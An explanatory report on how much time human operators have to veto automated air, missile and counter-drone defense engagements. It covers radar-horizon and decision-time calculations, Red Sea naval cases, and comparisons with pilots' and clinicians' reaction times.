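# Human veto over automated air, missile and counter-drone defense when only seconds remain

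## How an automated air defense fires, and where the person sits

Air and missile defenses find aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones in flight and destroy them before they reach a ship, a base or a city. A radar sends data to a computer, which separates threats from everything else in the sky, and a launcher or gun fires at the threats. Many of these systems can do all this without anyone pressing a button. A person at a console watches and may stop the shot.

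An engagement runs from the decision to fire at an object until the interceptor hits or misses. A veto is a person's decision to stop an engagement that the system would otherwise carry out. The veto window lasts from when the display shows what the system is about to engage until the last moment when a stop still has an effect. Against a fast missile, that window may be only seconds long.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defenses. It traces the first, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Laboratory during the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved since then, but the operating principle is the same.

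The shortest-ranged systems are close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, which serve as a ship's last line of defense. Shipboard combat systems such as the US Navy's Aegis link a ship's radars, computers and missile launchers, and reach much farther. Ground-based systems such as the US Army's Patriot work similarly against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets on a high arc after their engines cut out. Counter-drone systems use guns, small interceptors or radio jamming against unmanned aircraft. The Phalanx entered service at the end of the 1970s, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), and Patriot and Aegis followed in the 1980s, before many of their current operators were born.

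The software is also an old type. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, describes Aegis and Patriot as collections of fixed if-then rules. The same input gives the same output, and engineers can in principle work out afterwards why a system fired. The problems crews have had with these weapons therefore don't come from machine learning.

### From first echo to intercept

When an object comes over the horizon toward a ship or an airfield, the defense follows a series of steps that the military calls the kill chain, or the "detect-to-engage" sequence. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, also uses the second term. Details differ from system to system, but the order of the steps hardly changes.

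First the radar receives an echo from an object. The computer matches it with later echoes, and once it can calculate the object's position and speed, it opens a track, which is a running record of that object. People contribute little at this stage, having already chosen where to put the radar and when to switch it on.

The system then classifies the track as a missile, aircraft or drone, based mostly on how it moves. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx treats an object as a target if it is getting closer, its predicted path would hit the ship, and its speed falls between two pre-set limits, which the crew can change by hand. The test does not include what the object looks like or who is aboard.

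It is harder to identify the object, which means deciding whose it is. US doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) lists several kinds of direct evidence, including where the object came from, what an observer can see of it, what its electronics emit, and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. An interrogator sends this query as a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. The American Mode 5 encrypts both the query and the reply, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

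A correct IFF reply identifies a friend. No reply could mean a hostile missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Close-in guns seldom have IFF. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that many small friendly drones also lack it, and that some look just like the enemy's.

When direct evidence isn't enough to identify an aircraft, crews rely on procedure. Commanders set corridors, altitudes and times for friendly flights. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nothing else shows it is friendly. Crews also load the routes of airliners and friendly military aircraft into the system, which uses them to mark zones where it can safely fire. Together, the evidence and procedures determine whether the track is labeled friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

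Given time, an operator can check and correct that label by calling another unit, looking at the flight schedule, or remembering that a damaged jet is returning with its radio out. Aegis and Patriot can also assign labels automatically. Doctrine allows this because it saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but warns that it can lead to friendly fire, the shooting of civilians, or a "friendly" label on an enemy.

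The system then ranks each hostile track and assigns it a weapon. A close-in gun generally engages whatever will arrive soonest. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets, estimates where each rocket will land and whether that spot warrants an interceptor. People can change the order or hold a weapon back, and US doctrine separates permission to prepare a shot at a track from permission to fire it.

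Then the system fires, with or without a person's approval depending on its setting. The last useful moment for a veto depends on the weapon as well as the threat. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a decision cycle for Patriot in which the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the override on protective systems in general as happening before launch. Stopping a gun only prevents the next burst, because shells already fired can't be recalled.

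Finally, the interceptor hits or misses. The radar scans for what is left, and if the object is still coming, the crew and the computer choose a weapon again, with less time than before.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

A system with a person in the loop fires only if that person approves, while a system with a person on the loop fires unless that person stops it. If the operator freezes, or is still reading the screen when the time runs out, only the system with a person on the loop fires.

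Air defense crews can typically switch between the two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot and waits for approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defense systems, describes Patriot's two modes this way. Which mode a crew uses depends on the threat and the weapon. According to SIPRI, the Navy reserves Aegis's fully automatic mode for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run with a person on the loop, because they are the last line of defense. Militaries publish too little about their rules for outsiders to compare them closely.

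Two categories may be too few. Bode and Watts, who study international relations, use five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On the first level, people deliberate about a specific target before any attack. On the second, they choose from a list of targets that the computer draws up. On the third, the computer chooses the target and a person must approve the attack. On the fourth, the computer chooses and a person has a limited time to veto. On the fifth, the computer attacks with no person involved. Bode and Watts argue that the third and fourth levels can become the same in practice, because approval at machine speed is effectively a veto, so they class both as "on the loop".

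Whether a system requires approval or allows a veto, the operator looks at the computer's choice and accepts or rejects it, and a hurried approval may involve no more thought than a hurried decision not to veto. But if time runs out while the operator is still confused, a system that needs approval holds its fire, while one that fires unless vetoed launches. That difference can save a friendly pilot whose aircraft has been mistaken for a threat, so this report uses "in the loop" only for systems that cannot fire without a person's approval.

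Deveraux notes that a protective system finds no targets for most of the time it is switched on. When one does appear, the on-the-loop operator supervises the engagement without steering it. Hawley defines this kind of control as setting goals, reading status information supplied by a computer, and stepping in when something looks wrong. The operator therefore checks the computer's work largely against the computer's own display, but can add outside knowledge, such as a radio call, a schedule, or a judgment that the picture on the screen makes no tactical sense. Bode and Watts point out that the usual description of this job assumes the operator knows what is going on in the sky and understands the computer's targeting settings well enough to doubt a particular pick. From their study of air defense accidents, they conclude that operators don't always have either kind of knowledge.

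### Why designers automated the shot

In the Second World War gunners still followed aircraft by hand, though sights such as the US Navy's Mark 14 corrected for where the target would be when the shells arrived. Work traces the American push for more automatic defenses to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers. SAGE, the computer network that directed the air defense of the United States from the late 1950s, tracked aircraft automatically and showed operators which defenses could reach each one, but the operators still gave the order to engage. As aircraft went supersonic and missiles improved, they had less time to give it. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles. Navies everywhere took note, and the Phalanx was one result.

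The case for automation is strongest against ballistic missiles. Even Hawley, who spent years warning the Army about automation, concedes that the detailed steps of engaging a ballistic missile are too complex, and the time too short, for a person to take part in each one. Patriot crews first relied on the system's automatic mode for this purpose, against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Doctrine calls for commanders to plan and rehearse their responses beforehand, above all against ballistic missiles, because there will be no time to work them out during an attack.

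The number of targets is a separate reason to automate. In a saturation attack, more targets arrive at once than the defense or its crew can handle one by one, even if each alone might leave a person ample time. Russia's S-400 can reportedly follow more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, too many for any crew to work through by hand. Work describes the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis as intended for raids large enough to overwhelm their operators. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the Pentagon's 2023 directive exempted operator-supervised defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior-level review that some other autonomous weapons need.

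Work stresses that both systems can return to human control quickly, and that this matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. This is a real safeguard, but it differs from a veto. Changing the mode requires someone to know, before any shot is expected, that friendly aircraft are about to fly through. A veto comes later, when the system has already selected a track and the operator has to decide whether that selection is a mistake.

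### Two ways to be wrong

A defense can mistakenly hit a friendly or civilian aircraft, or it can let through a threat, which the military calls a "leaker". With the same radar and the same seconds to decide, a crew that reduces one error will usually make more of the other. Some missiles will arrive while the crew waits for better identification, but if it shoots at everything that fits a rough description, it will eventually shoot at a friendly aircraft.

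US doctrine acknowledges that commanders may have to accept weaker evidence that a track is hostile, and a greater risk of friendly fire, to let fewer attackers through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles attacking at once, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The same trade is also built into systems' settings, where it needs no one's attention. SIPRI notes that the land-based Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's version can also fire at small fast boats. It suggests the reason is the greater danger to bystanders on land.

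If the operator is inattentive or undecided, attacking missiles or aircraft can get through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the computer's misidentifications go uncorrected. A veto can save an aircraft that the system has wrongly marked as hostile, but it cannot stop a missile that the system has wrongly ignored. Any mistaken veto may also let a real threat through, and on a warship the operator deciding whether to veto is aboard the ship under attack.

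Writers on these weapons disagree about the operator's role, and Deveraux compares two images of it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, likens person and machine together to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's strength. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke reply that the pairing is closer to a minotaur, with an animal's head directing a human body, and that automated protective systems already work this way. Deveraux leans toward the minotaur, at least once the system is on, and thinks the human choices that matter come earlier.

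Yet militaries still put a person at the console and rely on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Does someone who can only say "stop", and has only seconds to say it, still exercise skill or judgment?

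## How many seconds a defense has

A ship's radar cannot see a missile that is still below the horizon. However good the radar is, this limits how long anyone has to think about a low-flying missile. Radio waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere, so a radar sees a little farther than a person standing at the same height would. Engineers allow for the bending by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which gives the usual approximation for the radar horizon:

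d ≈ 4.12 (√h_radar + √h_target)

Here d is the greatest distance, in kilometers, at which the radar has a clear line to the target, and h_radar and h_target are the heights of the antenna and the target above the sea, in meters. For an antenna at 20 meters and a sea-skimming missile at 5 meters, the horizon is about 27.6 kilometers away. Raising the antenna to 30 meters extends that to about 32 kilometers, and putting the radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters extends it to about 235. Increasing the transmitter's power does not let the radar detect a target behind the horizon.

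### The last useful launch

The time for deciding runs out before the missile arrives. An interceptor needs some distance to leave its launcher, turn toward the target and arm its warhead, and the crew wants the wreckage to fall short of the ship. Call the shortest distance at which a hit still does any good R_min. The interceptor takes R_min/v_interceptor seconds to fly that far, and meanwhile the target comes closer by v_target × R_min/v_interceptor. At launch, then, the target must still be at least R_min(1 + v_target/v_interceptor) away. Subtract that from the distance at which the radar picks up the target, divide by the target's speed, take off the time that the equipment needs for itself, and the result is the time left for a person:

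T = [R_detect − R_min(1 + v_target/v_interceptor)] / v_target − t_system

- T is the time, in seconds, between the system showing the target and the last useful launch.
- R_detect is the distance, in kilometers, at which the radar first picks up the target. It can be shorter than the horizon distance d but not longer.
- R_min is the minimum intercept range, in kilometers.
- v_target and v_interceptor are the two speeds, in kilometers per second, which the formula treats as constant.
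- t_system is the time, in seconds, that the equipment takes to open a track, classify it, work out a shot and get the interceptor away.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the minimum range is 2 kilometers, the interceptor averages 1 kilometer per second and the equipment needs 8 seconds. A missile that crosses the 27.6-kilometer horizon at 0.3 kilometers per second, just under the speed of sound, leaves about 75 seconds. One at 1 kilometer per second leaves about 16 seconds, and one at 1.7 kilometers per second, about five times the speed of sound, leaves about 5.

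The fastest of these missiles flies from the horizon to the ship in 16 seconds. The equipment uses 8 of those seconds, and the last useful launch comes about 3 seconds before impact, so a person has about 5 seconds to decide. The fastest missile is less than six times as fast as the slowest but leaves only a fifteenth of the time to decide, because the equipment takes 8 seconds however fast the missile flies.

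T is the longest someone could hesitate and still get a hit, so it is an upper limit on the time for a veto before launch. A crew that must approve each shot has all of T to do so. In automatic mode, the system can fire as soon as it is ready, which may leave the person watching almost no time to stop the launch. How much of T the operator gets depends on how the designers and the crew have set the system.

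### Why a slow drone can leave less time than a fast glider

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but the time they leave a defense also depends on their altitude. People who write about them often treat speed as the whole problem. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) discusses how to keep a person involved as the time for a decision approaches zero. But a hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to high altitude and then glides to its target, perhaps 30 kilometers up. At that height, it is above the horizon of the same 20-meter antenna from about 730 kilometers away. Even at 3 kilometers per second, it leaves nearly four minutes on the same assumptions, three times as long as the subsonic missile.

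The crew has those minutes only if the radar is powerful enough. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just detect the glider at 200 kilometers would need to be about 180 times as powerful to detect it at 730, other things being equal. Detection at 200 kilometers leaves the crew 56 seconds, and detection at 100 leaves 23. Even with minutes to decide, the crew might still lack a good shot, because the interceptor in this example would have difficulty hitting anything so fast.

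A small drone is hard to detect because its radar echo is weak and it may fly among birds, trees and buildings. If a radar detects one 1.5 kilometers away, it may be flying at 30 meters per second, about the speed of a car on a highway. Assume the defense has a gun whose shells travel at 1 kilometer per second and must hit the drone at least 200 meters away. If the equipment again takes 8 seconds, the crew has about 35 seconds, less than half the time it had against the missile, even though the missile flew ten times as fast.

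| Target | Speed (km/s) | Detected at (km) | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, subsonic | 0.3 | 27.6 | 75 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, supersonic | 1.0 | 27.6 | 16 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, hypersonic | 1.7 | 27.6 | 5 s |
| Glide vehicle, very strong radar | 3.0 | 732 | 233 s |
| Glide vehicle, weaker radar | 3.0 | 200 | 56 s |
| Small drone, against a gun | 0.03 | 1.5 | 35 s |

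### What uses up the seconds

When a target turns, the point where the interceptor would meet it moves. The interceptor loses speed correcting its course, so the crew has to fire earlier or accept a poorer chance of a hit. A weaving missile also flies a longer path, which gives the crew slightly more time. A glide vehicle can take away much more of the crew's time if its destination stays uncertain until late in its flight. If it can still turn toward any of several ports until it is 200 kilometers away, the crew at one of those ports may watch it for minutes without knowing whether to shoot, and then have about a minute once its destination is settled.

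Each second of delay in classifying a target leaves the crew one second less. If the supersonic missile in the table remains an unknown object on the screen for ten extra seconds, the crew has 6 seconds left instead of 16.

In *Golden Dome*, the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) assesses an American proposal for a much larger defense, which includes hitting intercontinental missiles while their engines are still burning. The defense would need 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to compute a first trajectory, and another 30 to work out what kind of rocket it is and whether it is on an attack or a test. The interceptor would then need 45 to 75 seconds to reach the missile, for a total of 120 to 150 seconds. A North Korean Hwasong-18 has to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle and 137 to reach Fairbanks. These estimates include no time for a person to decide, which would have to happen in the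 remaining 8 to 38 seconds if the target is Seattle, or at most 17 if it is Fairbanks. Lamb warns that such short decision times would require a great deal of automation and could lead to accidental nuclear war.

A crew also has less time to decide if it wants a second chance after a miss, because it has to take the first shot earlier. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the US Navy's director of surface warfare, discussed this at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), he says the Navy wants its ships to engage a threat at the longest possible range "to give yourself decision space". If the long-range missiles fail, the ship still has shorter-range ones, and after those the Phalanx gun.

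The crew gains that decision space after the first shot by giving up time before it. Suppose the crew needs 3 seconds to see that an interceptor has missed. To leave time for a second shot, it must fire at the supersonic missile when it is 14 kilometers away instead of 4, which cuts the time for deciding from 16 seconds to less than 6. Against the subsonic missile, leaving time for a second shot shortens the 75 seconds by only about 6. Against the hypersonic missile, the crew gets only one shot, because a second would require launching the first interceptor before the missile had come over the horizon.

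### Stopping an interceptor in flight

If the crew can abort an interceptor after launch, as Hawley describes for Patriot, they can also use its flight time to decide on a veto. Suppose the system fires as soon as its 8 seconds of processing end. The interceptor and the incoming missile then approach each other at their combined speed and meet about 19 seconds later if the missile is subsonic, 10 if it is supersonic and 5 if it is hypersonic. A person could use most of that time to stop the shot. The gain is greatest in automatic mode, where the crew may have had almost no time to veto before launch. A crew that has already waited until the last moment when a launch would be useful gains only 2 seconds.

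Being able to abort an interceptor in flight lets a crew fire first and keep checking the target. If it turns out to be friendly, they can sacrifice the interceptor to save the pilot. But a crew can also abort by mistake. In a June 2017 test, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-3 interceptor at a ballistic missile target, and a sailor who handled the ship's data links marked the target as friendly. This made the interceptor destroy itself, according to CSIS. The War Zone's *Report Says Missile Defense Test Failed Because Sailor Pushed The Wrong Button* describes the same error as a single button press while the interceptor was in flight.

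The cruiser USS Gettysburg may also have aborted a missile in a friendly-fire incident in December 2024, when it fired two missiles at American fighter jets over the Red Sea, hitting one jet and missing the other. Fox News reported that the second missile passed within 100 feet of its target, and that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., so anyone who had doubts after the first shot had at most about a minute to prevent the second.

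### What crews in the Red Sea reported

The best-known public figures for real decision times come from US Navy officers who defended ships against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that began attacking Red Sea shipping in late 2023 and was the first to use ballistic missiles against ships. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that these missiles travel at about five times the speed of sound and that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same figure in the broadcast and said the ship detects a missile one to two minutes before it arrives, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

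Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney gave a slightly wider range of nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to establish whether the missile was coming toward them and whether their weapons could reach it. They also had to make sure nobody was on deck, where a launch could cause injuries, so some of the time went to crew safety rather than to checking the target.

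Officers gave these estimates to reporters, and they didn't all count from the same moment. All three were talking about a decision to fire. Someone deciding whether to stop an automatic shot may have less time. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), puts the time that Aegis and Patriot leave a supervisor at a few seconds.

A radar can see a ballistic missile far beyond the 27.6 kilometers of the sea-skimming case because the missile comes down from a great height. Even so, the captains had only about 75 seconds between launch and impact, according to Palestine Chronicle, which quotes Cooper's interview with CBS. This second-hand figure comes from a partisan outlet, but it fits with Smith's account of seeing the missile one to two minutes out.

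The rest of the 75 seconds could go to tracking the missile, flying an interceptor out to meet it, and leaving time for a second try. Suppose the missile averages 1.5 kilometers per second and the crew wants to hit it 20 kilometers away. An interceptor at 1 kilometer per second needs 20 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch when the missile is 50 kilometers out, 33 seconds before impact. Of the 42 seconds before launch, the equipment takes 8. If the radar also has to follow the missile for 20 seconds before the computer can predict where it will land, the captain has 14 seconds left. The Navy's real numbers will differ, but a captain can easily have only 9 to 15 seconds even when the missile is in the air for more than a minute.

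Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack itself. The rule would exempt defenses against incoming munitions, because there the window is "a function of physics, not doctrine". Physics only partly determines that window. A navy can't move the horizon or slow the missile down, but it chooses how high to mount its radars, whether to keep one in the air, how far out to intercept, and how much delay to accept from its equipment. In the hypersonic case above, cutting the equipment's time from 8 seconds to 4 would give the crew 9 seconds instead of 5.

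The crews also had some time to prepare. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the area, told *60 Minutes* that a Houthi surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before a missile launch. *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* reports that Robertson's sailors relied on responses they had planned in advance. A captain who has expected a missile for five minutes and already knows how the ship will respond can do more with nine seconds than one taken by surprise.

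One cruise missile left the defense less time than any of these figures. On January 30, 2024, it came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. US officials told CNN that destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more (Bertrand, 2024, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). If the missile was subsonic, it was about 43 seconds from the ship at eight miles and about 5 seconds at one. Anyone supervising the gun would have had to settle any doubts about the target while the missile was still miles away.

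### Forty tracks at once

In a saturation attack, the operator's attention runs out before the time does. Suppose that N tracks appear together, that the operator has T seconds to veto any of them, and that each check takes s seconds. The operator can finish T/s checks, so the share of tracks that get one is at most

T / (N·s)

up to a limit of 100%. With 60 seconds, 40 tracks and 5 seconds per check, the operator gets through 12 tracks, or 30%. The system engages the other 28 without anyone having looked at them. If two of the 40 are friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabeled, and the operator picks tracks at random, the chance of looking at both is about 8%.

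More operators help if they divide the tracks between them. A US warship has 10 to 20 sailors on watch in its combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. But some of them are following other ships, listening for submarines or talking to pilots, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). Ziezulewicz interviewed several surface warfare officers for the article, most of them anonymously.

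A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that an officer checks a track by selecting it on the screen and working out what it is, which sailors call "hook and look". The captain said this is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. The crew may also have to repeat a check, because the radar system or the sailors sometimes swap the tracks of a drone and a friendly jet flying at about the same bearing and distance. If every track needs two checks, the operator in the example covers 15% of them instead of 30%.

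False tracks also take up sailors' attention. The former captain described long lines on the radar that look like something racing toward the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Much of this clutter comes from sand and weather, and sailors get used to deleting it. "Sometimes you'll drop clutter so routinely that you could end up dropping a missile," the captain said. Several ships also have to agree on what each track is, but one can impose its label on the shared data network even if another disagrees. A sailor who has correctly identified a friendly jet may therefore still see it marked as hostile.

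The targets that leave the least time may also be the quickest to check, as long as the speed and origin on the screen are correct. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen is easy to recognize from its speed and origin, whereas drones "just act like airplanes", which may be friendly or hostile. Slower tracks leave more time but also take longer to check, and they are more likely to be friendly aircraft.

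The spacing of tracks matters as much as their number. On October 19, 2023, USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over ten hours, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. That averages one target every half hour, and if they had been evenly spaced, a single operator could have checked each one many times. If all 19 had arrived together with a 60-second window, the same operator would have reached only 12. An attacker can therefore overwhelm the operator without buying faster weapons, by timing existing ones to arrive at once.

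A crew can make better use of its 12 checks by starting with the most doubtful tracks, which the computer can put at the top of the list. This helps with mistakes that leave some trace, such as an aircraft that fits the profile of a missile but is flying along an airline route. A friendly jet that the computer has labeled hostile on what looks like good evidence will be near the bottom, so the ordering does not help there. A five-second check may be long enough to read a track's speed, height and IFF status, but is seldom long enough to call another ship and wait for an answer.

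## What a person can do in a few seconds, compared with pilots and doctors

To stop a mistaken shot, an operator has to notice that the system is about to fire, understand that the target is wrong, decide to intervene, and press the control that stops it. Pressing the control takes the least time. Psychologists have timed steps like these since the nineteenth century, mostly with volunteers pressing keys in quiet rooms.

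### Pressing the button is the quick part

A rested adult waiting to press a single button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to press it. Choosing between responses roughly doubles that time. In *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, participants took an average of 554 milliseconds to respond.

The same experiment found that people took an average of 231 milliseconds to stop a movement they had already begun. *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance* describes a typical version of this test. An arrow appears, and the participant presses the left or right key to match it. In a quarter of the trials, a tone sounds just after the arrow, and the participant has to hold back. The computer adjusts the delay before the tone until the participant fails to stop half the time.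 Researchers then calculate the stopping time from that delay and the participant's usual reaction times.

That figure applies to an operator in semi-automatic mode who begins to doubt while their finger is already moving toward the approval button. In automatic mode, the operator must start a movement to stop the weapon, so the half-second figure is the better guide.

More options slow a choice down, but not by much. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces this finding to an 1885 experiment by the German philosopher Merkel, whose subjects rested ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the one that matched a numeral. Hick and then Hyman later showed that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the modern form of the Hick-Hyman law:

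T = T₀ + a log₂ N

Here T is the reaction time, T₀ is the time needed to see the signal and move, N is the number of equally likely options, and a is the extra time for each doubling of N. If a is 0.15 seconds, a common laboratory value, going from two options to 16 adds 0.45 seconds. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, practice can remove this delay, so that well-trained people respond equally fast however many options they have.

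The law applies only when the signal itself shows which response is right. It doesn't cover searching forty tracks for the one that is doubtful, which requires checking each track separately.

### Understanding takes longer

In these experiments the signal was always correct, so participants never had to doubt it. When an air defense system is about to fire at a friendly jet it has mislabeled as hostile, the console looks much as it does when the target is a real missile. No alarm marks the mistake, so the operator has to find it, which requires a good idea of what is in the sky, independent of what the system shows.

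People who have only been monitoring a situation need time to understand it. Drivers who take over from an automated car can usually take the wheel within a few seconds, but they may need ten seconds or more to work out where the other cars are, and longer to judge how fast those cars are moving. An air defense operator who has watched a quiet screen for hours may be in a similar position, and can't see the situation directly as a driver can.

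The table compares these times with windows of 5, 15 and 75 seconds, about the time available against the hypersonic, supersonic and subsonic sea-skimming missiles in the earlier examples. The times for obeying a command and recognizing an emergency come from aviation. The time for reading a track is the one assumed earlier for a raid of forty.

| What the person does | Rough time | Fits in 5 s? | Fits in 15 s? | Fits in 75 s? |
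|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press one button at an expected signal | 0.25 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose between two buttons | 0.55 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start to obey a rehearsed command | Up to 5 s | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Read one track's speed, height and IFF status | 5 s | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Work out the surroundings after only monitoring | 10 to 20 s | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Recognize an unfamiliar emergency and decide what to do | 35 s | No | No | Yes |

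In 5 seconds, an operator can carry out a decision made beforehand or act on an existing doubt. In 15 seconds, an operator who has been following events closely can look at a track, see something odd and stop the shot. In 75 seconds, an operator who starts with no idea what is happening can work it out and still have about 40 seconds to call another ship, which may not answer in time. All this assumes that the system waits for the operator, and in automatic mode it may not.

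### Five seconds in the cockpit

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the crew when another aircraft comes too close. If the danger grows, it issues a command to climb, descend or level off, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024), an advisory from the regional aviation safety group RASG-PA, gives pilots 5 seconds to start obeying the first command and 2.5 seconds for most later ones.

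Pilots are supposed to use these seconds to obey the TCAS command, without deciding whether it is right. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) instructs them to follow it even if air traffic control has told them otherwise. They also shouldn't assume that the aircraft they can see is the one that triggered it. A few other warnings take priority, such as those for a stall or for terrain ahead. In 2002 a Russian crew over Überlingen, Germany, followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS was commanding a climb, and hit a cargo jet whose crew was obeying its own TCAS command to descend. The collision killed 71 people.

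Many pilots still respond wrongly to collision-avoidance commands. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check responses to 1,176 commands. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, a short article by Drozdowski and Michalski on the same research, reports that pilots followed only 38% of the commands and did not follow, or flew opposite to, 58%. FlightGlobal reported that pilots flew the opposite way in response to 22% of commands to climb or descend.

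Some of these pilots were short of time rather than mistaken. The first check came 8 seconds after the command. After the pilot's 5 seconds, an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and a climbing aircraft needs longer. The results were much better at 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the commands incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski did not examine why. RASG-PA lists several reasons pilots have given, including misreading the command, suspecting a malfunction, and trusting their own view of the other aircraft.

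So trained professionals often fail at a five-second task in which they only have to obey. One remedy is to have the autopilot fly the maneuver, as it can on some Airbus aircraft. IATA and EUROCONTROL want the pilots of those aircraft to monitor the autopilot and take over if it doesn't follow the command. This puts the pilot on the loop, like an air defense operator, but the pilot's check is easier because it only involves comparing the aircraft's vertical speed with the commanded one. The pilot doesn't have to judge whether TCAS has misjudged the other aircraft.

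A rejected take-off can leave even less time. Before each flight the crew works out a decision speed, known as V1. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the captain can still stop on the runway. If it fails afterwards, the crew takes off and deals with the problem in the air. For example, a jet with a V1 of 140 knots that gains 4 knots each second goes from 100 knots to V1 in 10 seconds, when it is covering 72 meters of runway a second. A captain who notices a failure at 136 knots has one second to begin stopping. The crew can manage this because it decided beforehand which failures justify stopping at high speed and when it is too late to stop.

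The 2009 Hudson River ditching shows how much longer a crew needs when it has no ready answer. A US Airways Airbus A320 had just left New York's LaGuardia Airport when it hit a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed on the river about three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later had pilots try to reach an airport in a simulator. These pilots knew what was coming and turned at once, and they reached a runway in 8 of 15 usable runs.

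The investigators noted that a real crew couldn't have turned at once. They also had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning, to allow time to recognize the loss of thrust and decide what to do. That attempt failed. One run is weak evidence of whether the real aircraft could have made it back, and the investigators chose the 35-second delay rather than measuring the minimum a crew would need. But the delay was meant for two professionals who were already flying the aircraft and had an unmistakable sign that something was wrong.

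The crew had not practiced this emergency either. The manufacturer had designed the checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, and the airline's simulator exercise began at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine running again. The real aircraft never got much above 3,000 feet, and the pilots ran out of time during the first of the checklist's three parts. Training helped in other ways. The first officer had just completed it and found the right page immediately. The captain ruled out returning to LaGuardia because there would be nowhere else to land if the attempt failed.

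### Minutes in the clinic

Hospital staff treating a patient whose heart has stopped must act at once, but they have more time than a ship's crew facing a supersonic missile. They learn to spend no more than ten seconds checking for a pulse and to start chest compressions if they are unsure, because compressing the chest of someone whose heart is still beating does far less harm than waiting when it has stopped. Many public defibrillators work like an air defense system in semi-automatic mode. The machine determines whether a shock would help, but delivers it only when a person presses a button. The person's main job before pressing it is to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, much as the Carney's crew had to make sure that nobody was on deck.

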